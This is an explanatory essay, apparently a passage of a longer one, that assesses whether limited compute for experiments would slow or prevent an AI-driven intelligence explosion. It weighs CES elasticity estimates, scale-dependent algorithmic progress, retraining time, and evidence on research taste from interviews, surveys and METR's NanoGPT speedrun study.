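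Oberfield and Raval's estimate reflects more than short-run adjustment, because wage differences between areas last for decades and the factories had plenty of time to adjust. But the estimate holds constant the set of techniques anyone has invented. Oberfield and Raval show that if this set can change too, σ lies somewhere between their estimate and 1. This supports the direction of Jones's argument, but σ may not rise all the way to 1.

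Even if Jones is completely right, the result is a Cobb-Douglas function, which removes the ceiling, but r would still have to be above 2 at α = 0.5, or above 3 at α = two-thirds. A fall in α would help more, and might happen if the best techniques need fewer experiments. If new methods halved α from 0.5 to 0.25, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from 5.7 to 32. Tadepalli's model is similar in that its tasks are complements, but an explosion is possible because AI keeps taking over more of the tasks that only people could do.

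#### A thousandfold change

Forethought's worry about extrapolation applies to everyone who uses the formula, including people who expect an explosion. A typical estimate of σ comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital only about doubles, but automated research could change that ratio a thousandfold or more.

At α = 0.5, doubling the labour raises research effort by 41% in the Cobb-Douglas case, by 40% at ρ = −0.2 and by 38% at ρ = −0.4. Nobody could tell these apart with existing data on AI research. But a thousand times the labour would multiply research effort by 32, 10 and 4.9 respectively.

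The CES function also assumes that σ stays the same over the whole range, and economists chose it largely because it is convenient. Oberfield and Raval avoid assuming any particular function for manufacturing as a whole. Their σ describes how the sector responds to a small change from current wages. Whitfill also accepts that σ in AI research might not be constant, and that this is a problem for predictions spanning several orders of magnitude.

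### Is it the right formula?

Some critics reject the CES function outright. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, it implies that a company with today's researchers but only an abacus for computing could progress at most 5.7 times as fast if it had unlimited computing power, because the function treats researchers and computing power symmetrically. This is obviously wrong, since modern chips would speed up its progress by much more than that.

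The usual defence is that α would not be 0.5 in that company, because compute would be so scarce that another researcher would add almost nothing and nearly all the weight would be on compute. Today's companies pay very high prices for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is close to useless at the margin. This works as a defence of the starting point, but the historical record is harder to explain.

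Suppose that compute per researcher has grown about 10,000-fold since 2012, which is a rough guess, and that researchers and compute matter equally today. Doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would then have raised research effort by only 1.5% if ρ = −0.4, or by 9% if ρ = −0.2. The 1.5% figure is very hard to believe, because a few people with good ideas made so much difference in that period. If researchers and compute were strong complements, companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but that share has grown.

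Strong complementarity would fit the history since 2012 if progress depends on near-frontier experiments and K measures those instead of raw compute. Each such experiment is a sizeable fraction of the size of the largest training run. By this measure, K has grown far less than raw compute because the largest runs have grown too, and companies would have to keep spending more on chips just to run the same number of experiments. Whether this is the right measure depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models.

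Another option is to give up the symmetry. Perhaps more compute always helps, because the same staff can run bigger experiments, while the benefit of more labour stops growing once every experiment is as well designed as it can be. This avoids the abacus problem and still limits what labour can do. It also has the odd, though not absurd, implication that extra staff would eventually be worthless even if a company kept adding chips along with them.

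Others would replace the CES function with a law of motion in the style of Jones that has a separate term for each input:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × (A^a × K)^κ × (A^b × L)^λ

Here a measures how strongly software improvements increase the effective compute for experiments, b measures how strongly they increase the effective labor of the AI researchers, and κ (kappa) and λ are the returns to each input. With the hardware fixed, progress accelerates if aκ + bλ is larger than β. This model has the advantage of accounting for how improvements build up over time, whereas the CES function alone describes how much effort a company gets from its inputs at one moment.

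But the lack of a ceiling is an assumption of this formula. It multiplies powers of K and L together, which is the Cobb-Douglas case again, with σ equal to 1, so it can't be used to test whether the inputs are complements. The two approaches are also compatible, since the CES function can go inside the law of motion. Whitfill and Wu put theirs there, with A^a × K in place of K.

That replacement changes the conclusion for complements. The ceiling on research effort now rises with A^a, and if the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, an explosion is possible when r is above 1/a. If a is 0, software progress doesn't reduce the compute an experiment needs, and no value of r is high enough. If a is 0.5, r has to be above 2. If a is 1, the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the number of researchers grows, and the threshold returns to 1, however strongly the two inputs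 complement each other.

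## Do experiments get cheaper as AI software improves?

Forethought argues that experiments need less compute as AI software improves, which would put a well above 0. AI research needs chips only to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In Forethought's example, algorithms become so efficient that a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments at that scale. On this view, the sceptics are wrong to assume that a fixed supply of chips means a fixed supply of experiments.

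### If experiments keep pace with AI researchers

If a is 1, experiments get cheaper exactly as fast as AI researchers do, and r only has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate, however low σ is. This is because the CES function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the output. If F stands for the CES function, and K and L for the experimental compute and AI labour the company starts with, then software that is A times as efficient gives

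Y = F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

and the law of motion becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only A changes, and σ affects only F(K, L), which sets the initial pace. At ρ = −0.4, there is still a ceiling at any given moment, but it rises with A, from 5.7 at the start to 57 once software is ten times as efficient.

This is a strong reply to the argument from factories, but it creates a problem for the estimates of r. If better software will reduce the compute each experiment needs, it presumably did so in the past too, which would mean research effort has grown faster than counts of staff and chips suggest. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year while training efficiency tripled each year, so the number of experiments it could run at a given level of ability grew about 11-fold a year. Replacing 3.7 with 11 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58. If efficiency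 instead grows tenfold a year, the same adjustment lowers r from 2 to 0.86. On these figures, progress would have no fixed ceiling but still wouldn't accelerate.

OpenAI probably did not run 11 times as many experiments each year, because it used much of the saving to experiment on better models. Advocates could give this answer, but they would be conceding a lot to the sceptics.

### Experiments near the frontier

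A sceptic can accept that experiments on models of a fixed ability get cheaper but argue that research needs near-frontier experiments instead. Researchers may learn little from a test on a model the size of GPT-3 about how to build a far more advanced one.

Let T be the compute in the largest training run, and suppose a near-frontier experiment uses 1/x of it. The number of such experiments a company can afford is then

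E = x × K/T

E stood for research effort in the simplest law of motion, but from here on it means this number. Whitfill and Wu use the same ratio in one of their regressions. If a company has nine times as much compute for experiments as for its largest run, and an experiment needs 1% of that run's compute to count as near-frontier, the company can run 900 near-frontier experiments.

Better algorithms multiply the effective compute of the experiments and of the training run alike, so A cancels:

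E = x × (A × K)/(A × T) = x × K/T

A company that doubles its efficiency usually trains a better model on the same chips, and a 1% test of the better model takes as many chip-hours as a 1% test of the old one. So if research depends on E, a is 0 and the fixed ceiling applies again.

The cancellation depends on what the company does with its efficiency gains. It could instead keep the ability of its best model constant and train it with less and less compute. T would then fall, and E would rise in proportion to A. The company would have more AI researchers, though no smarter ones, and could later use this much larger workforce to build better models. If it used half of its doublings in efficiency to shrink the training run and half to improve the model, E would grow as A^0.5, so a would equal 0.5. The company can therefore partly choose the value of a, but a higher value means slower growth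 in the ability of its best model.

#### Did scarcity slow progress in the past?

Forethought thinks past algorithmic progress is evidence against the near-frontier argument. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it did not.

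The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected support the first step. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used in notable training runs has been growing four- to fivefold. If both rates had held for ten years, E for the whole world would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64. But the 3.3-fold rate is recent, and frontier companies never had access to most of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's, so with the same four- to fivefold growth in training compute, its E would have fallen by only 8 to 26% a year.

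Whether fewer experiments mean slower progress also depends on what happened to labour. Suppose that E fell sevenfold while the number of researchers grew tenfold, with ρ at −0.4. If experiments and researchers matter equally today, researchers must have been the scarcer input ten years ago, and research effort has grown 2.7-fold since. If the two mattered equally ten years ago instead, effort has fallen by almost half. The sceptic can therefore hold that near-frontier experiments have only recently become the main constraint, which is consistent with the historical record. The record does rule out the stronger claim that they have been the main constraint all along, unless the measurements of progress are misleading, which is possible for reasons discussed below.

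### Between fixed and proportional

If a is between 0 and 1 and σ is below 1, the researchers eventually outgrow the experiments, and research effort approaches a ceiling proportional to K × A^a. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(aλ−β), which is where the requirement that r exceed 1/a comes from. It can also be written as

a × r > 1

At r = 1.5, a must be above 0.67, and if r is 1 or less, no value of a below 1 is high enough. These thresholds follow from the model, and nobody has measured the actual value of a.

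Progress can still accelerate for a while when a × r is below 1. For example, if r = 1.5, a = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, and AI researchers start at today's level of human labour, progress would speed up until software was 32 times as efficient and then slow down. But automation would probably start with more labour than that. If it started with more than about six times today's labour per experiment, progress would immediately jump in speed and slow from then on.

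Participants in an online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper derived a similar condition in a different way. They treated the efficiency of experiments and the efficiency of AI researchers as two separate technologies, each with its own law of motion, and assumed that the same kind of research effort improves both. With σ below 1, whichever technology improves more slowly limits the overall rate of progress. An explosion then requires returns above 1 for both, leaving aside the implausible case in which ideas get easier to find.

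The two conditions agree. If a doubling of cumulative effort produces r doublings of A, it produces a × r doublings in the number of experiments per chip, so a × r is the return to research on reducing the compute each experiment needs. A company could therefore collect better evidence by tracking how much compute it needs to settle a typical research question and comparing that with the growth in its research effort.

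The participants in that discussion saw no particular reason for the two efficiencies to improve at the same rate. Most experiments consist of training, while running AI researchers is inference, and a technique that speeds up one may not speed up the other. The gap could narrow if more experiments consist of generating data, which is also inference. One participant preferred to assume, as a first approximation, that the two improve together, at least when researchers are testing small changes to a design and the new algorithms help small models as much as large ones. That last condition has not held for much of the history of language models.

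### Improvements that grow with scale

Scale-dependent improvements are algorithmic advances that help large training runs more than small ones, or help only large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) identified such improvements while trying to explain an earlier estimate that training language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

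In ablations on a small transformer, they first replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the components they tested gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

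They found most of the missing gains by training both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the two trend lines are extended to the training runs of 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early transformer.

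Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale. Including smaller changes, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings in that total. For a small run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the gain over the whole period could be as low as 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote growth rates from an earlier version of the study, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

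#### How progress can seem to continue

The same study gives an example of how larger training runs can be mistaken for new discoveries. A hypothetical company trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with more compute and never changes the algorithm. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The apparent improvement arises because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

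This weakens Forethought's argument that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Discovery may have slowed while larger runs kept increasing the gains from earlier discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that only more training compute does. If AI research were automated in such a world, a company with a fixed supply of chips could discover much better algorithms and be unable to improve its models with them.

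Cunningham and colleagues regard the study as conclusive that past progress favoured large scales. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is much less certain, because the experiments stop at models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier. Changing the gap between the two trend lines' slopes by up to 25% either way moves the total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Researchers have also spent far less effort on learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might do better than the study suggests. Independent checks are hard to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from models' test scores, but has too little data across different scales to examine the question.

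#### What this does to r

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the study to estimate how fast training efficiency would have improved without larger runs. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had been held at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the progress in that case would have come from the transformer.

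Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that if algorithmic progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would also halve, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, which could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. This is a significant concession, because Forethought is otherwise optimistic about an explosion. The paper classes the problem as a shortage of compute, since it would arise however much data the company had.

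Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 already includes some allowance for scale, so halving it would count part of that effect twice. The OpenAI estimate of 0.96 has no such correction, so it would be reasonable to halve it to about 0.5.

Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests thinking of a separate pool of possible improvements at each scale, which researchers can explore only once they have enough compute. We could then infer little about future pools from past ones, and the pool available to a company whose largest runs use 10^32 operations might be much richer than today's. This is possible, but it is a reason to be less certain about r, not to expect a higher one. Also, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing would have only one pool to explore, and its very large workforce might exhaust it quickly.

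#### Can small runs find them?

Scale dependence also affects a. If the next important advance looks unimpressive in small models, companies won't find it with cheap experiments and will have to keep paying for large ones. Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses what this would mean for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. Its summary describes the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only a few parts of a large network for each word) as breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale.

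This is too strong for the transformer, which beat the LSTM by a factor of about eight even in tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. They detected the widening gap by training at several sizes and extending the trend, which an AI researcher with a small budget could also do. The figure of 88% that sceptics take from the study is in doubt unless trends from tiny models are reliable. If they are reliable enough to show that most past gains depended on scale, they should also help researchers spot the next such gain.

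Hindsight made the job easier for Gundlach and colleagues, who knew which design would win and had good settings for training it. Researchers before 2017 had to choose among many candidates. The history of Chinchilla scaling is less encouraging. An earlier rule, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, came from experiments on models that were too small and left some of the parameters out of the count. The two rules converge in efficiency within the range tested and diverge beyond it. The small runs had misled researchers, who discovered the error by training larger models.

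Mixture of experts is harder to judge because estimates of its benefit differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both studies the gain increases with scale. Small experiments can also overstate how well an idea will work at larger scale. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering out low-quality training data helps small runs but harms large enough ones.

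Reinforcement learning may be an even harder case. It needs some successes to reward, and a small model may rarely succeed at the tasks that matter. Forethought expects these methods to depend strongly on scale but found no clean measurement of this, partly because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages that also affect the result.

The best evidence in the other direction is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Forethought takes this as a sign that AI researchers could skip many large experiments. But predicting how one chosen design will perform as it grows is easier than choosing between designs, since the design that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale. Some research, such as work on prompts or on the code that lets a model use tools, also needs no large training runs,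 and better researchers may choose more informative small experiments. The value of *a* therefore probably varies a lot by type of research, from close to 1 for work that transfers well from small models to close to 0 for work that doesn't.

### Experiments take time as well as chips

Even if experiments were abundant, researchers would still have to wait for their results. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as a 100-day training run on all of a company's chips would take 100 days on 1% of the chips, or one day on all of them. A hundred such experiments take 100 days either way, but if the company runs them one after another, each result can inform the next. AI researchers who think quickly might well prefer running them in sequence. But each step of training builds on the last, so beyond some point adding chips no longer makes a run much shorter.

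The final training run poses the same problem on a larger scale. If AI researchers find a better algorithm and the company needs three months to train a model that uses it, the next generation of AI researchers arrives three months later. Progress might then be limited to one generation every three months, if training runs kept taking that long.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) argues that the need to retrain would slow an explosion without preventing it. Its central estimate is that, ignoring retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of about 1.2. With retraining, a company must also halve the length of its training runs, or they will take up a growing share of each cycle. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute.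 The pace then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The extra doubling matters more when progress would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings. But retraining never makes progress slow down instead of speeding up, as long as the company can keep shortening its runs.

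That calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The model assumes that software efficiency doubles about once a month at the start, roughly ten times today's pace, and that the company divides its compute equally between research and continuous retraining. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite efficiency, which in practice means that progress reaches some limit the model leaves out.

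| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Training takes 30 days at the start | Training takes 100 days at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Here retraining makes an explosion last 2 to 3.5 times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter by then or companies find large improvements that don't require retraining. It considers the values in the bottom row extreme.

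These durations are probably too short, because the model has no separate limit on experiments. It assumes that the rate at which research compute turns into progress depends only on how productive the AI researchers are, so the months in the table apply to a company for which a is high enough not to matter. On the other hand, the model leaves out improvements that a company can apply to a finished AI system, such as better tools, better prompts and ways to run it more cheaply. Forethought thinks these could allow a very fast take-off with no retraining from scratch.

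Companies also choose how long their training runs last. They train for months because waiting costs less than buying more chips, and Forethought expects them to prefer shorter runs if a model could become outdated within weeks. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make the run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. Using less compute for the largest run would also let a company run more near-frontier experiments, because E rises as T falls. A company could therefore ease both constraints by accepting slower growth in the ability of its best model.

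## Can better researchers make do with fewer experiments?

A company that is short of compute for experiments can also try to learn more from each experiment. How much this helps depends on the kind of labour that automation adds. It could add more researchers, faster researchers, or researchers with better ideas and judgement than today's staff. The CES function represents all three with a single number, L.

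Extra researchers of the same quality would end up queuing for chips, as sceptics describe. Making researchers faster has a similar problem, because someone who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, which sets out the take-off assumptions behind AI 2027, used informal polls to estimate how much this would slow research. In one poll, six AI safety researchers guessed how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their present pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, whose work needs more compute, and guessed 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. On those numbers, making everyone 30 times as fast would speed up progress about sevenfold.

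Better researchers might not need more experiments, because they could choose ones they learn more from. Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The factory estimates of σ provide no evidence about research taste, because none of the factories that Oberfield and Raval compared had staff who were far better at the job than staff elsewhere, or who thought 30 times as fast.

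### Where skill saves compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. In this scenario, the company had enough extra compute to run the copies, and its other compute kept growing at the usual rate. The table shows their guesses as multiples of today's speed. The middle columns mostly refer to the experimental part of a project, and the last one to AI progress as a whole.

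| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of staff and chips | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than from bugs | More than from bugs | About the same as from bugs | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "Massively" faster | Little effect | 2.5 to 10 |
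| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 3 to 10 |

These people do similar work, and they disagree about almost everything except that there would be some gain.

Choosing better ideas could save the most compute, since it avoids some runs entirely. One interviewee thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, and that automated researchers would find more of them. Another thought that many people are already good at choosing, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. AI models were poor at this until recently. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models of the time did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better, although a system built for the task reached 63.6% accuracy.

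A researcher can also design one run to answer several questions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes how to do multiple pretraining experiments in a single training run. This works only if the experiments don't affect each other's results, so the paper proposes a test that uses less compute to check for this before the run begins. The method can't help with every question, because one model can't contain two rival designs for the same component.

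The compute saved by stopping bad runs early is easier to measure. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the settings, the code and the first 20% of real training runs, and had them predict the rest. In one pilot study, they used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose which run to continue in each group. This took between a third and 43% less training compute than keeping the runs that were ahead at the time, and the chosen runs finished close to the best. With the same compute, a company could do about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many such comparisons.

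The forecasts were much less accurate for reinforcement learning, where the rewards are noisy, and no method could reliably tell which runs would fail. Even when the curves are smooth, the run that leads halfway through may not finish first. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives the example of tuning the batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each update. Runs with different batch sizes can overtake each other during training.

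Extrapolating from small models can fail because some improvements depend on scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. Small experiments are often limited mainly by coding time, so abundant AI labour would at least make them much more common.

Catching bugs before a run probably saves more time than compute. Companies usually test code at a small scale first, so most bugs are gone before a large run starts. At Kyutai, too, failed runs were frequent but used relatively little compute. The mistakes that waste a lot of compute may be the ones that don't crash anything, such as an experiment that answers the wrong question. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, describes a case from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly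 as possible. An AI agent called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

Faster code lets the same chips run more experiments, but only up to the speed of the hardware. If a run uses 40% of the arithmetic its chips can do, perfect code would make it 2.5 times as fast. Any further speedup would require a method that uses less arithmetic, or less precise arithmetic. One interviewee thought companies already use their chips efficiently, especially in large experiments, which use most of the compute.

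### If everyone were as good as the best

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median of the eight answers was a factor of 6.25. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, it was 3.25.

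A real company would gain less than sixfold, because it already employs its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that replacing today's mixture of staff with people who all match the best would provide half of the effect in multiplicative terms, which is a 2.5-fold gain (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). They also paraphrase the question instead of quoting it, and the paraphrase doesn't mention compute, though elsewhere they describe the answers as assuming a fixed compute budget. Anyone who imagined that better staff would also get more chips would have given too high a number.

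It is hard to know how much weight to give these guesses. Eight friends of two forecasters are a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample, and they were guessing about two imaginary companies. Still, they know the work well and thought quality matters a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed fourfold before they saw the answers. They also point to the very high pay of top researchers, which shows that companies value the difference but not that it saves compute. The survey also covers only differences between people, so we can't use it to estimate how much an AI with better taste than any human would add.

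### Slow and fast companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, with 4,000 researchers and a year to work. SlowCorp has a week and 800 researchers, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and 200,000 researchers, all of them world-class. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

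They guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of the time or less. If so, they argue, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also bring at least about a tenfold speed-up, and their best guess is 20-fold. Someone who expects much less has to explain why extra labour stops helping at exactly the level of today's researchers. A species that thought at a fiftieth of our speed could have wrongly claimed the same about its own researchers.

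The CES function can explain why losing labour would slow research much more than adding labour would speed it up. At ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, a hundredth of the labour would slow research 26-fold, but a hundred times the labour would speed it up only 3.9-fold. The curve bends around the point where labour and compute matter equally. A sceptic can argue that we are near that point, since companies spend heavily on both and researchers keep asking for more compute, whereas SlowCorp's staff would have little reason to ask for more because they wouldn't have time to use what they had.

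Greenblatt and Lifland find this coincidence unlikely, because research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without either input becoming useless. This argument does not apply to near-frontier experiments, as a reply to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* points out.

The two steps might also differ for other reasons. People spend much of a week getting started, so cutting their time from a year to a week may hurt more than extending it to 50 years helps. The few best researchers may also matter most, in which case SlowCorp loses more by not having them than AutomatedCorp gains by raising everyone else to their level. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that there is a ceiling just above today's speed, but the figures of 10 and 20 are guesses about imaginary companies.

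### How low could the maximum be?

Forethought doubts that the maximum speed-up is below 10 or 30, partly because of savings much like those listed above. The published interviews support these doubts less than one might expect. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the geometric mean of the five overall estimates at about 5, for 900 times the labour. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the value of ρ that sceptics borrowed from factories, the CES function gives 4.8 for that much labour.

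Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the interviewees' answers upwards for two reasons. The interviewees were estimating all AI progress, about half of which comes from larger training runs, so they double the mean to 10 for software alone. That matches a ρ of −0.2, the lower end of Forethought's range. The scenario also has more and faster researchers but not better ones, so they multiply by another 2.5 for quality and get about 24.

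Multiplying separate savings together gives much higher numbers, but they are hard to believe. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their list of savings for AI researchers as good as the best humans and got a factor of 417, which they thought was too high. The third interviewee's guesses multiply to between 400 and 20,000, but the interviewee expected progress to be only 20 times as fast.

Stopping failed runs early and avoiding them in advance save some of the same compute, so the two savings don't fully multiply. Suppose a company does 100 runs of equal size, and ten succeed. Stopping every failure a fifth of the way through would cut compute use from 100 runs' worth to 28, a 3.6-fold saving. Avoiding half of the failures in advance would cut it to 55, a 1.8-fold saving. Doing both would cut it to 19, a 5.3-fold saving, less than the 6.5-fold saving from multiplying the two. Even a researcher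 with perfect foresight would have to do the ten successful runs, so avoiding failures can't save more than tenfold in this example.

A sceptic can therefore accept a low maximum without being absurd, and Forethought agrees that this position is worth exploring. The sceptic would say that companies already prepare their largest runs carefully, and that the remaining questions can only be settled by doing those runs. One interviewee's gut reaction was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

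The best reply is that better researchers would also have better ideas. If each successful run improved the software three times as much, the tenfold limit in the example would become thirtyfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI at the limits of intelligence could gain a factor of 1,000 or more from choosing better experiments. They infer this from the large differences between human researchers, which show no sign of levelling off at the top, but they call such reasoning highly speculative. Nobody has evidence about how well a researcher far better than any human would choose experiments, and the maximum speed-up depends heavily on this.

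### Is one cheap route enough?

Companies may be able to switch to whichever route to better AI needs the fewest experiments, which Forethought calls a "strongest link" view. If so, a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it blocked every route. Possible routes include improving scaffolding, the code and prompts that help a finished model do its work, and using AI to produce training data for its successors. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, uses little compute and depends more on talent.

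This makes a complete halt less likely, but a route that needs little compute can sustain progress only if it makes AI better at research and keeps doing so after the easy gains are gone. Improvements to scaffolding may stop helping once they have got everything they can from the underlying model. Producing training data takes considerable compute. It appears to have taken over a third of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, and a company still has to train models to find out whether the new data helps. Once the low-compute routes stop producing gains, progress slows to the pace of the routes that need more compute.

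### Where taste comes from

If researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, a shortage of experiments may also limit their taste. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using 2,653 records of real experiments. They asked a language model to predict how much a proposed change would help, either with or without records of earlier experiments. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and real rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing scores about 0.

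Records of past results from the same research setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, raising a model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Across 13 models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them. This is good evidence for the sceptic, because past results helped far more than extra thought.

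But experience was also reusable. Records from four other settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a setting the model had no records from. All the experiments together took about 172,000 chip-hours, or 1.3% of what Olmo 3 used. A company could give its accumulated records to every AI researcher at once, whereas people take years to gain experience. However, the tests of transfer between settings used models of 100 to 190 million parameters, and taste in near-frontier research may require records of near-frontier experiments, which would accumulate slowly.

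Research taste is harder to learn and measure when no experiment settles who was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. On a selected set of clearer cases, experts' estimated accuracy was 77%, while the best model, Fable 5, reached 60%.

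AI might eventually need much less experience than people do. A comment on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* suggests that an intelligence explosion may depend on AI learning to find good designs with far less feedback. If so, the way human researchers learn would be a poor guide to how much experience AI would need.

### A contest with cheap experiments

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what limits research when experiments cost very little. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

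METR later interviewed two of the leading contributors, who had set 25 records between them. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work. The contributors' intuition got better with experience, but the remaining ideas got harder to find, so they did not feel that they found improvements faster.

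METR then gave AI agents 32 chips and up to about $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a single agent could spend about as much on them as the two people had spent on all 25 records. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The comparison suggests that researchers with less taste need more compute, though it is unfair to the agents in some ways, because they started after the easy improvements were gone and METR thinks its own set-up encouraged wasteful experiments.

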